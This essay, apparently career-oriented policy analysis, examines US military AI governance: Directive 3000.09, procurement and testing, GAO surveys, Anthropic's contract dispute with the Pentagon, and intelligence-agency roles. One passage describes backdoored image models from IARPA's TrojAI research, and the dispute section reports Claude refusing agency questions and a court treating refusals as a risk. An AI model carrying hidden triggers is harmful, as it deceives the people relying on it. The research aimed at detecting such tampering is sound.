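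Several weeks later, after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claimed that the memo had "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment.

The memo's text doesn't support that claim. It never mentions Directive 3000.09, autonomous weapons or human judgment. The memo's classified annex could support the claim, but Human Rights Watch cited the memo, not the annex. Later events also count against the claim. In June, Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive, which would be odd if Hegseth had already cancelled its main requirement. In September, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the requirement as current policy.

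Human Rights Watch was right to worry, though. A directive, not a statute, requires the senior review, so the new board might be able to waive it. Under the directive, only the deputy secretary can waive the review, and only for urgent military need. But the memo grants the board's power in general terms, with no exception for weapons and no rule for resolving a conflict with the directive. A programme manager in a hurry would have a reason to try the board first.

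The "any lawful use" language removes a different safeguard. No American law bans autonomous weapons, so a company that accepts the standard terms can't use its contract to impose a stricter limit than the directive does. Limits on these weapons therefore depend more on the directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite by itself, and on the legal review. That review depends on lawyers who feel free to object, which is less certain since Hegseth dismissed several of the most senior ones.

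### Where the rules stand in late 2026

Trump's June memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and told him to review it every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described how the relatively obscure directive had suddenly become central to an argument about whether the government has adequate limits on AI in war.

As of early December, the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version of the directive. The new version may be late, or the Pentagon may have issued it without releasing it. If the directive has changed, the defence committees should have received a notice, but the notice needn't be public. The 2023 text is therefore the latest available, and its requirement for human judgment most likely still applies.

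An update wouldn't have to loosen the rules. The memorandum asks for AI systems that respect the chain of command and are reliable, controllable and properly tested. It doesn't mention human judgment over the use of force, so the drafters could keep that phrase, cut it or finally define it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions and keeping the overall approach. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would go further and treat the software that links sensors, targeting and weapons as a weapon system. That might bring targeting software under the directive for the first time, which would be a bigger gain for safety-minded drafters than anything in the 2023 revision.

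The yearly review lets officials respond when the technology changes, but it also gives each new set of leaders an easy opportunity to remove any rules they dislike.

In April the Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine, a document few people can read that sets out the official procedures for deciding what to attack. The new edition, which Bloomberg obtained, envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. It warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide any. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

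That reply describes current practice, but Directive 3000.09 doesn't guarantee that the practice will continue. As Allen pointed out, the directive never required a human in the loop. A weapon that starts an attack while a person watches could satisfy it if the senior reviewers agree. So the military could make its weapons much more autonomous without changing the rule that most people think prevents this. Military Times reported that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional commission in September that an approval button doesn't by itself demonstrate control.

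American support for the Political Declaration is also unclear. The Trump administration doesn't seem to have withdrawn from it or reaffirmed it. In February 2026 the United States and China declined to sign a separate set of principles on military AI at a summit in Spain. The 2023 endorsement probably still stands formally, but there is little sign that US officials are recruiting new countries to join.

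The power to write the next rules may also be moving to a small office under Owen West, who directs the Defense Innovation Unit. The office runs Agincourt, a project Hegseth created when he announced his planned Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, to prepare for the command by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* predicts that the office will become the main influence on policy, spending and testing priorities for autonomous systems over the next few years. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that the office was already setting internal deadlines.

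The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a robotic and autonomous systems command with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. Under this proposal, the organisation that wants the weapons would also help judge whether they work. The provision was only in the Senate's version of the bill, so it may not become law.

### Restraint or permission?

People who favour joining can present this history as a success. A mid-level civilian who understood the technology led the drafting of a rule that required senior officials to review autonomous weapons twice. The rule remained in force after the president it was written under and his successor had left office, and Horowitz built on it a decade later. Even an administration that dislikes bureaucracy ordered an update rather than a repeal. The directive may also have had effects that were never recorded, for example if a programme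 manager dropped an autonomous mode from a design to avoid the review.

Critics can argue that the directive mainly serves to permit autonomous weapons. It gives developers a route to approval and gives diplomats a reply to anyone who wants a treaty. Human Rights Watch argued in 2023 that it facilitates the development of these weapons as long as officials follow the process. The directive doesn't define its key term, its exemptions have grown, and there is no public example of a weapon it stopped.

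The critics are probably more accurate about how much the text forbids, but they tend to compare it with a ban, which was almost certainly not available in 2012. Carter probably would not have signed one, and a later secretary could have cancelled it if he had. The realistic alternatives were a vaguer policy or a later one, and the directive looks like a modest improvement on both.

The directive's long life is weaker evidence than it first appears. For most of those years, it didn't block any weapon that leaders badly wanted, so nobody had much reason to attack it. The real test is whether it lasts when the Pentagon wants to field large numbers of autonomous weapons quickly and the reviews slow that down, which has only just started to happen.

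Scharre and Horowitz both drafted policy for leaders who wanted a careful rule, or at least didn't mind one. Whoever is drafting the update Trump ordered has far less freedom, and the leaders above them have made clear that speed comes first. That person might still preserve the sentence on human judgment or get targeting software into the definition, but they might equally spend a year helping to write a weaker directive. An applicant for such a post should ask who has the final say over the draft and whether that person wants to keep the senior review.

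## Whether insiders can shape what is bought and tested

Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover software that suggests targets for a person to approve, so most of the limits on that software have to come from how the Pentagon buys and tests it. Far more people work on purchases than on directives, and fairly junior staff make some of the important decisions.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose an Army command wants software that scans drone video and flags possible rocket launchers for an analyst to check. Officers in the command first write down what they need, and a requirements office approves the document.

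A careful officer could add an error limit at this point, but it's easy to choose a bad one. For example, the officer might require the software to find 95% of launchers and wrongly flag no more than 1% of other trucks. In a district with 10 launchers and 2,000 other trucks, software that just met this limit would flag nine or ten launchers and 20 harmless trucks, so about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. For only a tenth of its flags to be wrong, it could wrongly flag only about one truck in 2,000. Someone who has worked with machine learning would probably notice this, but an expert on rockets might not.

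The next step is the solicitation, in which the Pentagon invites companies to bid. A programme office describes the job, a contracting officer runs the competition, and a panel scores the bids. A careful panel member could insist on testing each product on video its maker has never seen, and on giving the result real weight in the score. This takes expertise that agencies often lack. According to GovWin IQ's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request*, officials at the Pentagon and three other agencies told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that a shortage of data scientists and software engineers made it harder to define requirements, set performance measures and judge vendors. This shortage is better evidence for joining than a general lack of AI skills would be, because it affects the tasks where a careful person could add a safeguard.

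The contracting officer then signs a contract, with advice from lawyers and the programme manager. Useful terms include the right to examine the model, a record of every flag, and advance notice of updates so that the Army can test the software again. An Air Force official told GAO that suppliers' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). That information is much easier to demand before signing than afterwards.

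A well-written contract term may help only one project, though. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* reports that GAO reviewed 13 AI purchases and concluded that key agencies weren't systematically collecting lessons from them, which makes good contract terms harder to reuse. An insider who wrote a good retesting clause would also have to get it into other offices' contracts.

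The company and the programme office then test the software under controlled conditions, before Army testers try it with soldiers, smoke, decoys and farm machinery. The number of trials matters as much as their realism. For a tester to be 95% confident that the software wrongly flags fewer than one truck in 100, it must check about 300 trucks without a mistake. If the schedule allows only 50 trucks and the software makes no mistakes, the true error rate could still be nearly 6%. The stricter limit of one in 2,000 would require about 6,000 trucks. A careful tester could refuse to call the software proven after 50 trucks, even if the programme manager likes the result.

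The programme manager or a more senior acquisition official decides whether to accept the product. They could send it back, or accept it only for use in open desert, where it did well. Testers can recommend either option but generally can't impose it.

In the last step, the unit and the programme office share responsibility for monitoring the software in use. It may perform worse if an enemy changes its camouflage or starts using a new truck. GAO said in 2023 that deployed AI needs continuous monitoring in case new data degrades its performance, according to HS Today's *‘Critical Oversight, Resources, and Provisions’ Needed for DoD Acquisitions*. A careful official could require a monthly comparison of the software's flags with what analysts later found, and set an error rate at which the unit must switch the software off. The unit also needs another way to do the job, because hardly any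 commander will switch the software off if the Army has reassigned the analysts who used to watch the video.

### What fast-track contracting leaves out

The Pentagon can merge or skip many of these steps. It often buys software through other transaction agreements, which fall outside most federal purchasing rules. In March 2025, Hegseth told the department to use these agreements and similar fast routes by default for software. A short description of the problem can replace the long requirements document, and companies pitch ideas for solving it. The winner builds a prototype, and if it works, the Pentagon can move to full production without a new competition.

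The prototype trial may then become the main test, and terms written for a small experiment may carry over to a system that thousands of people use. An official who wants a retesting clause has to ask for it in the first few weeks, possibly before anyone knows the software will matter.

Sometimes no one writes a requirement for the AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that companies had brought AI capabilities to some agencies that had no specific AI requirements. For example, a supplier might add a language model to planning software that the Pentagon already uses, and it would then be unclear who was supposed to set the standard for testing the model.

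Fast routes do have some advantages for a careful insider. A small team can put a prototype in front of soldiers within months, find out that they approve every flag without looking, and change the screen before the design is fixed. The official who runs the trial may also have more discretion than anyone in a large programme, where dozens of offices have to agree. So speed gives more influence to the first few people, such as the prototype's designers, and leaves later reviewers, such as final testers, with less to do.

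### Cuts to the test office

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work. The armed services run most tests themselves, but the office approves the test plans for major programmes and independently assesses the results.

With half the staff, the office has to watch fewer programmes or spend less time on each. The office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems months before the cuts, and now has fewer people to help programmes apply it. There is no public sign that Hegseth has restored the posts.

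It's much harder to say how many faults the smaller office has missed, because no one appears to have published a count and a missed fault may not show up until troops use the weapon in combat. The office also concentrates on large programmes, so it might never have looked at something like the launcher software. The cuts are therefore a serious loss for major weapons that use AI, but they may make little difference to the many smaller software purchases that never had such a check.

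Seven months after the cuts, GAO published a review of Pentagon weapons testing that recommended involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) presents this as a way to get weapons to troops faster. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. This suggests that an insider may get further by arguing that early testing saves time than by arguing for caution. Even a leader who cares only about speed can see why a company should find a fault in month three, when it can fix it more cheaply than in year three.

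### Ten projects and 64 tasks

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026) is the best public evidence on whether officials apply the Pentagon's responsible AI rules. GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon (the five armed services, two intelligence agencies and three other bodies) and asked an official in each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI (software that carries out tasks with some independence).

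Six of the ten officials said they had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said its requirements weren't aligned with the six responsible AI tenets in the Pentagon's 2021 memo, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after it entered service.

The finding that six officials had identified risks is probably the least worrying of these. Military AI always carries some risk, so those six may have looked harder than the four who hadn't identified any. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain why three officials didn't know about monitoring.

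The four projects without matching requirements are a more serious problem. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports the answer as meaning that none of those projects' requirements matched the tenets. If so, the officials had left the tenets out of the document that specifies what the company should build and the tester should check, but hadn't rejected them. An insider could fix that by adding a few paragraphs at the first step, without a policy change.

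GAO's review shows that projects can get under way without requirements that match the tenets, but ten projects are too few to show how common this is. Pentagon officials had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026 and thought the true total was probably higher. Even if GAO had picked its ten at random, four out of ten would be consistent with anything from about 12% to 74% of all projects. GAO didn't claim that its sample was representative, and it relied on what officials said about their own work.

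The survey also predates the biggest recent push to speed up the system, so it can't show what that push changed. Officials answered it between 12 June and 14 August 2025, about five months before the department was told in the January 2026 memo to put speed first.

GAO also checked progress on the Pentagon's 2022 plan to put responsible AI into practice. Of the plan's 64 tasks, 29 were incomplete in April 2026. That count gives a minor training course the same weight as a new test method, so it is a poor measure of how much important work remains. One of the first tasks the department finished was appointing a responsible AI lead in each of its main parts. Some of those leads may be better placed than headquarters staff to get a requirement changed.

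The Responsible AI Working Council, which is supposed to help these people share what they learn, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that they had problems during the gap that working together could have eased. The council was meeting again when GAO reported, but still had no charter setting out roles or how often it had to meet. Its organisers told GAO they had been busy with guidance on generative AI and government-wide work on AI risk, according to Military Times. Both are responsible AI work, so the lapse looks more like a result of too few staff than of hostility to the subject.

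### What the empty posts mean

A 2023 memo authorised the Pentagon's AI office to fill ten responsible AI posts, including one for an AI ethicist. Only three of the posts were occupied in February 2026.

People who favour joining can see this as an opportunity. If three people cover the whole department, a fourth might make a big difference, and the applicant wouldn't be displacing someone equally careful. Six of the ten bodies in the survey said that sharing tools and good practice would help them apply the tenets, so whoever took the job would have willing colleagues. The earlier formula for counterfactual impact favours joining most strongly in this case, because the job would otherwise go unfilled.

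But officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the posts while the office restructured after its move under the head of research and engineering. The restructuring might explain a short delay, but the posts had existed since 2023, and the Pentagon advertised for engineers through War Force in June 2026. It evidently wanted people to put AI into use more urgently than it wanted people to check it.

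Each reading could be right for some posts. Staff in the armed services may badly want help that the department's leaders don't want to fund. An applicant can tell which is the case by asking whether a post has funding and approval to hire, which matters more than how long it has been empty.

The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staffing shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, a GAO representative told NPR in a report carried on KJZZ's website, but that was only eight days after GAO's report came out, so the delay proves little so far. Older recommendations have waited longer. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations, including one to set a timeline for working out who belongs to its AI workforce.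 GAO is another outside body that has good information but can't compel anyone to act on it, which makes the committee staff who can write such an order more important.

Someone who did get one of the seven posts might not do purely protective work. Officials told GAO that the responsible AI division's task was to speed up adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring, and also to streamline policy barriers. This isn't necessarily bad, because a division that helps projects pass a good test will probably have more support than one that only blocks them. But the same person could end up both designing tests and helping projects avoid them.

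### Anthropic's two limits

Government staff could write all the safeguards described so far. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to keep two safeguards of its own in a military contract.

The US military was already using Claude on classified and sensitive systems. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays an Al Jazeera report that Claude was used in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still banned "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

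Hegseth's January memo required AI contracts to permit any lawful use, which conflicted with both bans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which is based on the court's opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept the new term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

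On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Claude a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. Contractors may also have to report where they use Claude in Pentagon work and stop using it if the department tells them to, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

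The Pentagon had a serious argument that elected leaders and the officials they appoint are supposed to decide what the military may lawfully do, and that a commander can't safely depend on software whose maker might object in the middle of an operation. Anthropic could reply that a company is normally free to decide what it sells, and that the Pentagon could have bought from someone else. If the Pentagon had accepted that reply, it would have ended the contract without barring contractors from using Claude.

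### What OpenAI agreed to

The Pentagon did buy from someone else. OpenAI, which signed within hours, said its deal protected much the same limits that Anthropic had wanted.

OpenAI said at the time that the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes, but that the models could not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract fixes those rules as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon couldn't escape the limit by loosening its policy later. OpenAI also kept the models on its own cloud systems, with its own safety software and cleared OpenAI engineers involved. A few days after signing, the two sides added wording against deliberately using the models for surveillance of Americans, but Caitlin Kalinowski still resigned soon afterwards.

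The weapons limit is weaker than it sounds, because a weapon that passed the senior review under Directive 3000.09 could select its own targets without breaking the rule the contract refers to. Anthropic's ban would have applied regardless of what the directive allowed.

OpenAI's technical controls may be more effective than the wording of its contract. If its engineers can see how the software behaves, they might notice a forbidden use and object. But that depends on how much the Pentagon lets them see, which outsiders cannot check. The company also has a commercial reason not to object often.

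### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one of them. She found that the Pentagon had acted from "a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic and had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and it gave the government the benefit of the doubt on national security, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The judges thought the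 Pentagon could reasonably fear that people would die if Claude refused to work during a battle.

Anthropic argued that the law was meant for suppliers with hostile motives. The majority held that the law required no bad motive, but the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, disagreed. The majority also decided that the failed contract talks, not Anthropic's public statements, had caused the designation, which is hard to reconcile with Judge Lin's finding. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

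This reasoning could affect how people test military AI. AI companies train models to refuse some requests, and the court accepted that refusals can count as a security risk. A model used for intelligence work is faulty if it won't answer a legitimate question about nerve agents, but many people would call it a safeguard if the model refused to help plan an unlawful strike. Somebody has to decide which refusals a supplier must remove. A technically skilled insider could have real influence over that decision, provided the leaders who approve it don't regard every refusal as disobedience.

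On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*), but courts rarely grant such requests. As of early December the court doesn't appear to have decided, and the designation it upheld remains in force.

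The two sides haven't moved closer. On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two bans in the court's account, and it isn't clear from public sources which terms he meant. Michael also said the Pentagon no longer used Claude for war activities, although it had used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

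### Who had the power

Political leaders mostly won this dispute. Hegseth chose the contract term, set a three-day deadline and found another supplier almost immediately. A court could still undo the designation, but that wouldn't require the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's limits or buy its software.

Anthropic had little power over the Pentagon while its rivals were willing to sell. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on the same two bans, Hegseth would have had to choose between accepting them and using much weaker AI. Anthropic did show that a company can refuse and survive. It says it lost billions of dollars in business because of the exclusion, but it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. A smaller company that depended on military sales might not have lasted until the first court ruling.

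Career officials hardly appear in the public accounts. The chief information officer's order carried out a decision Hegseth had already made, and nobody has described a contracting officer who could have saved the two bans. Some career officials may have argued for a compromise in private. The public evidence suggests that a mid-level official can't keep a restriction that the secretary has personally decided to remove.

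However, Hegseth's new contract language only stops companies from limiting what the Pentagon may do with their software. Officials can still require the software to work well, with a low error rate, a record of every flag and a screen that makes the analyst look at the video before approving a target. They could also write something close to Anthropic's first limit as a government requirement, for instance that the software must not pass a target to a weapon until a named person has approved it. Leaders could remove that requirement, but they would be overruling their own staff's judgement about what the military needs, and couldn't justify doing so by objecting to a supplier's veto.

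Insiders therefore probably have more influence over how well military AI works than over what the military uses it for. That will satisfy someone who mainly fears that software will mistake a bus for a troop carrier, but it will do little to reassure someone who fears that commanders will use accurate software to fight an unjust war or watch their own citizens.

The dispute also strengthens the case for working in Congress. If contracts have to allow every lawful use, the law is the main limit left, and a statute banning a use would restrict every supplier's software at once. Military Times reported that three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote a letter in September saying recent events had made them worry that agencies were putting rapid adoption ahead of governance. Someone on their staff could draft an amendment that, unlike the letter, would be binding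 if it passed.

### The British rules

The UK Ministry of Defence has put more of this into formal rules. JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, requires project teams to assess and deal with safety, legal and ethical risks from the first idea until the system leaves service. Teams must also record their decisions, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people.

For the launcher software, that would mean someone had to consider wrongly flagged trucks before the ministry invited bids. A worried tester could also go to a named person, the senior officer responsible for AI in that part of the ministry. The American system is vaguer. At a hearing in May 2025, the Republican congressman Don Bacon complained that the Pentagon had plenty of senior people but "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

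JSP 936 is an internal policy, so the ministry can rewrite it without asking Parliament. The senior officers work for the organisations whose projects they oversee, so they may feel the same pressure to deliver as everyone else. An assessment can easily become a form that a team fills in after choosing the product.

There is very little public evidence of how the rules work in practice. In January 2025, the House of Commons Defence Committee criticised the gap between the ministry's ambitions for AI and its progress, but JSP 936 was then only about two months old. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, doesn't appear to have checked whether project teams follow JSP 936, and Britain has no equivalent of GAO's survey.

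The UK has clearer rules than the United States, and there is better evidence that US officials don't always follow theirs. This doesn't show that British projects are more careful, because nobody has published answers from British officials to the same questions. The most useful evidence would be a purchase that the ministry changed or stopped because of a JSP 936 assessment, but it doesn't seem to have made any such case public.

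## How the question differs in intelligence agencies

Most intelligence jobs carry no authority over weapons or purchases. People in these jobs affect military AI mainly by shaping what commanders and politicians believe, especially about rival countries. The United States has 18 intelligence agencies, half of them inside the Pentagon, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates them.

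### What the staff do

Suppose an agency intercepts a message saying that a rival navy now lets software launch missiles without human approval. An analyst has to judge whether this is true, and a senior colleague has to decide whether to warn the White House tonight or wait.

Suppose analysts had put the chance that such a system exists at 10%, and that sources like this one report it 80% of the time when it exists and 20% when it doesn't. In 1,000 similar cases, the 100 real systems would produce 80 reports, and the other 900 cases would produce 180 false ones. So the message raises the chance to 80 in 260, or about 31%. That justifies looking harder, but a president who hears only "a source reports" may think the system almost certainly exists.

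Other staff choose the software that analysts use. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) reports that the CIA plans "AI coworkers" to help analysts draft and edit their judgments, and to sort material for review. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, is also exploring AI for sorting. An analyst never sees what the software ranks too low, so a careful official might have people read a random sample of what it discards. If the software discards 100,000 messages, and analysts find two important ones in a sample of 1,000, it has probably missed roughly 200.

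Intelligence officers also supply the names and locations that commanders use to choose targets. Israel's Lavender system did this when it marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Programme managers fund research, and a few officials write the agencies' internal AI rules.

Demand for some of this work is growing. In its June 2026 memorandum, the White House told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI, including how other countries govern it. It also ordered the creation of a reserve of AI experts from outside government who could help when needed, which might suit someone who doesn't want to join an agency.

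The director, Jay Clayton, has also led a White House task force on AI since October. The task force is considering requiring AI developers to report incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). His intelligence staff may therefore gain some influence over civilian AI rules, though it isn't clear how much of the task force's work they do.

### One job, as advertised

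In June 2026 ODNI advertised for a technical director for AI in its Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technologies, at a salary of $143,913 to $197,200. According to ODNI's *Technical Director for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the director follows AI development around the world, with a focus on adversaries, and tells the other agencies what the technical developments mean. The subjects to follow include "risk and governance structures". The director also finds and helps fill gaps in what the agencies collect about foreign AI, and supports briefings for senior officials.

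Someone worried about an AI race could do a lot in this job, such as explaining that a rival's system probably wouldn't work in combat despite an impressive demonstration, or getting agencies to collect evidence on whether the rival's generals trust their own software. But they couldn't decide what the Pentagon does with that information.

Hardly anyone entering AI safety could have applied, because the post was open only to current federal employees. Applicants from other agencies also needed their employer's endorsement and either a Top Secret clearance with a polygraph test or the ability to get one. Applications closed after 15 days. The notice also included a question about how applicants would advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities. A safety-minded applicant could have answered honestly by citing the part of the June memorandum that calls for reliable and controllable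 AI, but the question would deter some people.

### Why accurate assessments matter

The best argument for taking a job like this is that countries sometimes race against threats that don't exist. In the late 1950s, American intelligence estimates predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range nuclear missiles, and politicians warned of a "missile gap". Satellite photographs helped analysts cut the figure, and in September 1961 they estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers.

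An accurate assessment removes one bad argument for an arms race, but leaders may have others. In the same example, the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because the armed services and their supporters in Congress had other reasons to want them.

A country's AI capability is also much harder to measure than its missile stockpile. John Beieler, then the intelligence community's AI chief, told The Washington Times (2024) that it is hard to judge who is ahead because the advantage in software can change from day to day. Satellite photos of a data centre don't show how good the model inside it is. This makes people who understand AI more valuable to an agency, but it also means even very good analysts will often be wrong.

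A second argument is that governments are unlikely to accept treaties that seriously limit military AI if they can't detect cheating. When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear forces in 1972, each relied on its own satellites and sensors to check that the other was complying.

Violations of an agreement limiting military AI could be very hard to detect. Two identical drones might differ only in software that lets one attack without approval, and an update could turn that feature on overnight. Inspectors would probably need access to code, logs or training records, and somebody has to work out in advance which of these would reveal a violation. Intelligence staff are well placed to do this, although outside researchers can do much of it too. An agency that learns about a rival's data centres while checking compliance could also use that knowledge to plan an attack on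 them.

### What secrecy hides

After a leak in 2013 revealed that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls, its director said surveillance programmes had helped to stop 54 terrorist plots. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body whose members could see the classified files, examined the phone records programme. In January 2014 it reported that it had found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

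Many of the people running the programme presumably believed it was saving lives. Someone who joins an agency to limit harm from AI could make the same mistake for years, because friends, journalists and academics can't examine the work and correct them. A tester in an ordinary Pentagon office can at least discuss the work with civilian engineers.

Surveillance makes the moral problem worse. Software that translates intercepted calls and links them to travel records could help find someone planning an attack, but the same software could also follow a protest organiser. Intelligence agencies may collect, keep and share information about people in the United States for approved purposes, according to guidance disclosed in November 2024 and described in DataGuidance's *ODNI discloses Intelligence Community Guidance on Acquisition and Use*. The engineer who builds the software usually doesn't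 decide what those purposes are. In 2014, 43 reservists from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, refused to take part in surveillance of Palestinians. Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance of Americans was one of the two issues in its dispute with the Pentagon.

The June memorandum forbids using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" but leaves open who decides what is lawful. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* asks whether it should be the AI company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress. In practice, an agency's own lawyers usually decide first, often in documents the public can't read. That gives people who care about privacy a reason to take those legal jobs. It also means that surveillance deemed lawful may still be harmful.

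Staff of the congressional intelligence committees can check secret work without doing it, because they hold clearances but work for a different branch of government. Martin Holmes, who oversees the NSA's work on AI and other subjects for the House committee, previously worked at ODNI. His path is a plausible one for someone who wants to learn how the agencies operate and then hold them to account.

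### Jason Matheny and IARPA

Jason Matheny is probably the best-known example of someone who went from studying catastrophic risks to a senior intelligence job. He worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and he argued in a 2007 paper, *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, that preventing extinction could be worth the cost even if extinction is unlikely. In 2009 he joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, and he directed it from 2015 to 2018.

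His clearest achievement there was in forecasting. As a programme manager, he ran Aggregative Contingent Estimation, a tournament that began in 2011. Five research teams recruited volunteers to estimate the chances of events such as a country leaving the eurozone, and IARPA scored them with a measure called the Brier score. In its simplest form, this is:

(*forecast probability* − *outcome*)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Over hundreds of questions, this scoring penalises people who sound certain and are often wrong.

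The winning team, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, beat a control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, according to Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015). Because the methods and much of the data are public, this is unusually good evidence that an intelligence official produced something useful. But Tetlock had studied forecasting for decades before IARPA paid him, and another manager might have funded him.

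It's much less clear that the tournament changed how agencies brief presidents. A classified prediction market that came out of the same effort ran for about ten years before closing in 2020. In 2013 the journalist David Ignatius reported that the best volunteers were about 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read secret material. The comparison was never made public, so outsiders can't tell whether the two groups answered the same questions under the same conditions.

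People also associate Matheny with IARPA's research on tampered AI models. An enemy could add doctored pictures to the data used to train a model. For example, the model might recognise tanks correctly unless they carry a particular symbol, in which case it calls them lorries. Ordinary tests would miss this, because testers wouldn't know which symbol to try. IARPA's TrojAI programme gave researchers collections of models and asked them to work out which had been tampered with.

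IARPA launched TrojAI in 2019, after Matheny had left, and Jeff Alstott managed it. Matheny may have encouraged the early work, but there isn't enough evidence to call the programme his.

One internal rule is easier to link to Matheny. Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, described in *Technology Roulette* (2018) a set of questions that Matheny had IARPA's programme managers consider before starting research. They included how quickly a rival could turn the technology into a weapon, whether the United States would regret developing it if someone stole it, and how foreign intelligence might misread the programme. Someone worried about catastrophic risk would ask the same questions. There is no public list of projects that IARPA dropped because of the answers.

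According to The Cipher Brief's *Jason Matheny*, Matheny next became founding director of CSET, a think tank at Georgetown, and a member of the National Security Commission on AI. In 2021 the commission recommended that the United States publicly state that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Matheny was one of 15 commissioners, so the recommendation can't be credited to him alone. He then worked in the Biden White House, and in 2022 took over RAND, a research organisation that does a lot of government work. Politico reported in 2023 that RAND had helped draft parts of President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

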